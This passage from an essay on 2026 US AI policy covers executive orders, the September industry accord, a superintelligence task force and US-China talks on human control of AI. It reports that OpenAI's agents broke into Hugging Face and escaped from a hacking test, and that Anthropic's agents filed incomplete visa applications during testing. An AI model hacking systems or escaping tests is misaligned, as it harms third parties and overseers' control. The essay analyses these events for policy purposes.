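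PPC Land (2026), a digital marketing news site, calls the logic of the 2026 order "structurally identical" to that of the repealed 2023 order, because both let the government see powerful models before the public gets them. They share that purpose, but the 2023 order required companies to report and covered more dangers. An earlier draft of the 2026 order would have allowed 90 days for the review. Trump was due to sign that draft in May but held off after industry objected.

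Outsiders also cannot check how the process works. On 9 September a group of organisations objected that the process was confidential and asked the president to publish the framework that agencies had written under the order (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The Congressional Research Service noted that gaps would also open if a major developer declined to take part or if the criteria for covered models were too narrow.

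A presidential memorandum issued the same week did address control, but only of the systems that the armed forces and intelligence agencies use. It requires these systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It also lets agencies end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against the administration's policy, a provision that Klare connects with the dispute over Anthropic's limits on Claude. So the memorandum addresses the risk of a supplier controlling the government's AI as well as the risk of AI that nobody controls.

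### After the break-ins

By the time Trump met the heads of the AI companies on 29 September, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and Anthropic had disclosed several accidents of its own. The resulting accord has four layers: controls within each company, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it, as did OpenAI's president.

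Loss of control appears in the first layer. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, companies are to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and after release, in areas that include hacking and biological and chemical threats. They are also to make sure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways, as OpenAI's agents had done in July. On this point Trump, who opposed regulation, obtained a broader promise than his predecessor had in the White House commitments of July 2023.

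The promise is loose. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it doesn't set up a common auditor or specify how to test a model, so two companies could pass very different audits. The text says only that it "may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

In October Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. At its first meeting it commissioned a report from the president's science advisers. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the report's subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". No federal document since the repeal of Biden's order had treated loss of control and weapons so equally, although a report does not have the force of a rule.

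MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Clayton said the task force was considering compulsory incident reports and gave the example of Anthropic's agents, which had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. He said of AI products that hack into websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that the first meeting did not discuss new laws. The task force's recommendations are due in February 2027.

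Other parts of the government still focused on misuse. On 5 November the Justice Department launched its own task force to stop "bad actors at home or abroad", meaning foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters, from manipulating AI (Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026)).

Talks between the United States and China have dealt more with control of AI than with weapons, at least in public. In September the two governments agreed to regularly discuss AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for warning each other about incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said that they would also exchange methods for testing models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command" (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). When Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi asked that AI remain under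 human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

Bessent also said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting mentions this agreement. It would address the slower route to losing control, in which people hand over decisions one by one. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommended.

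Congress has passed nothing comparable to the state laws, but some of its members now talk about loss of control more bluntly than most advocates did in 2023. In late November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that people might not keep control of AI far more capable than themselves. Meta's leaders had declined to sign the extinction statement three years earlier. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared the essay and called for a ban on artificial superintelligence.

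### Why hacking outlasted biology

Weapons stayed on the government's lists of AI risks after January 2025 partly because officials in both parties understood them. The renamed American institute, the 2025 AI Action Plan and the 2026 accord all mention biological threats, and President Trump told the United Nations in 2025 that he wanted to prevent disasters involving biological weapons. Loss of control, which didn't involve a familiar enemy, disappeared from most federal documents.

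But the fact that biological risk was easy to understand did little to strengthen defences against it. The screening policy lapsed, the team shrank, and spending on biological defence fell slightly in Trump's first year, according to a Council on Strategic Risks analysis cited by the *Post*. Hacking, by contrast, got an order with deadlines of 30 and 60 days. Klare names Claude Mythos's skill at finding software flaws as one of several reasons for the administration's change of mind. No model had done anything as visible in biology. Agencies such as the NSA were already responsible for dealing with hacking, whereas no single agency had ever been responsible for biosecurity. DNA screening was also closely associated with President Biden, whose directives the new administration wanted to remove regardless of their content.

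So the dangers that got federal money and deadlines in 2026 were those that officials had seen happen and could assign to an existing agency. That helps explain why loss of control returned when it did. Trump signed the June order after nearly three years of rules and proposals about misuse, and it still left out loss of control. The accord included it less than four months later, and the main change in between was the break-ins. Klare also lists rogue behaviour by models among the reasons for the June order, but nothing in the order's text reflects that.

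Concern about misuse probably did help in one way. The loss of control involved hacking, which officials were already watching for because breaking into another company's computers is a crime whether a person or a model does it. If the agents had only misled OpenAI's staff, they would have attracted much less attention, and the accord might not have mentioned them. Hacking became the entry point that Amodei had hoped biology would be, but only because of an accident.

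No government built its first rules on loss of control, so nobody can tell from the record how much the choice of argument in 2023 mattered. Officials might have ignored such rules, or they might have had supervision of companies' internal tests in place before July 2026. Europe is the closest comparison, since it started from product safety and individual rights, but it differs from the United States in too many other ways for its list of risks to show what a different argument would have achieved in Washington. The incidents were also connected to the emphasis on misuse, since OpenAI's agents escaped from a hacking test of the kind the 2023 proposals had asked for.
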